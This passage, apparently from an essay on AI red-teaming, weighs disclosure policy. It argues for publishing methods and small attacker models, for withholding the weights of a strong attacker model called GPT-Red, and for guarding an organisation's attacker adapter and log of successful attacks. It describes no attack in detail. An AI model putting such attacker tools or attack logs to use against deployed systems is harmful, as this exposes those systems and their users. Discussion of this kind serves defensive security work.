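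On balance, it seems right to publish the methods and the small attackers, but to withhold the weights of an attacker like GPT-Red while models it can easily break are still widely used. An organisation that trains its own open challenger faces the same choice on a smaller scale. Its adapter and its log of successful attacks show how to break its production system, so it should guard them as carefully as its passwords.
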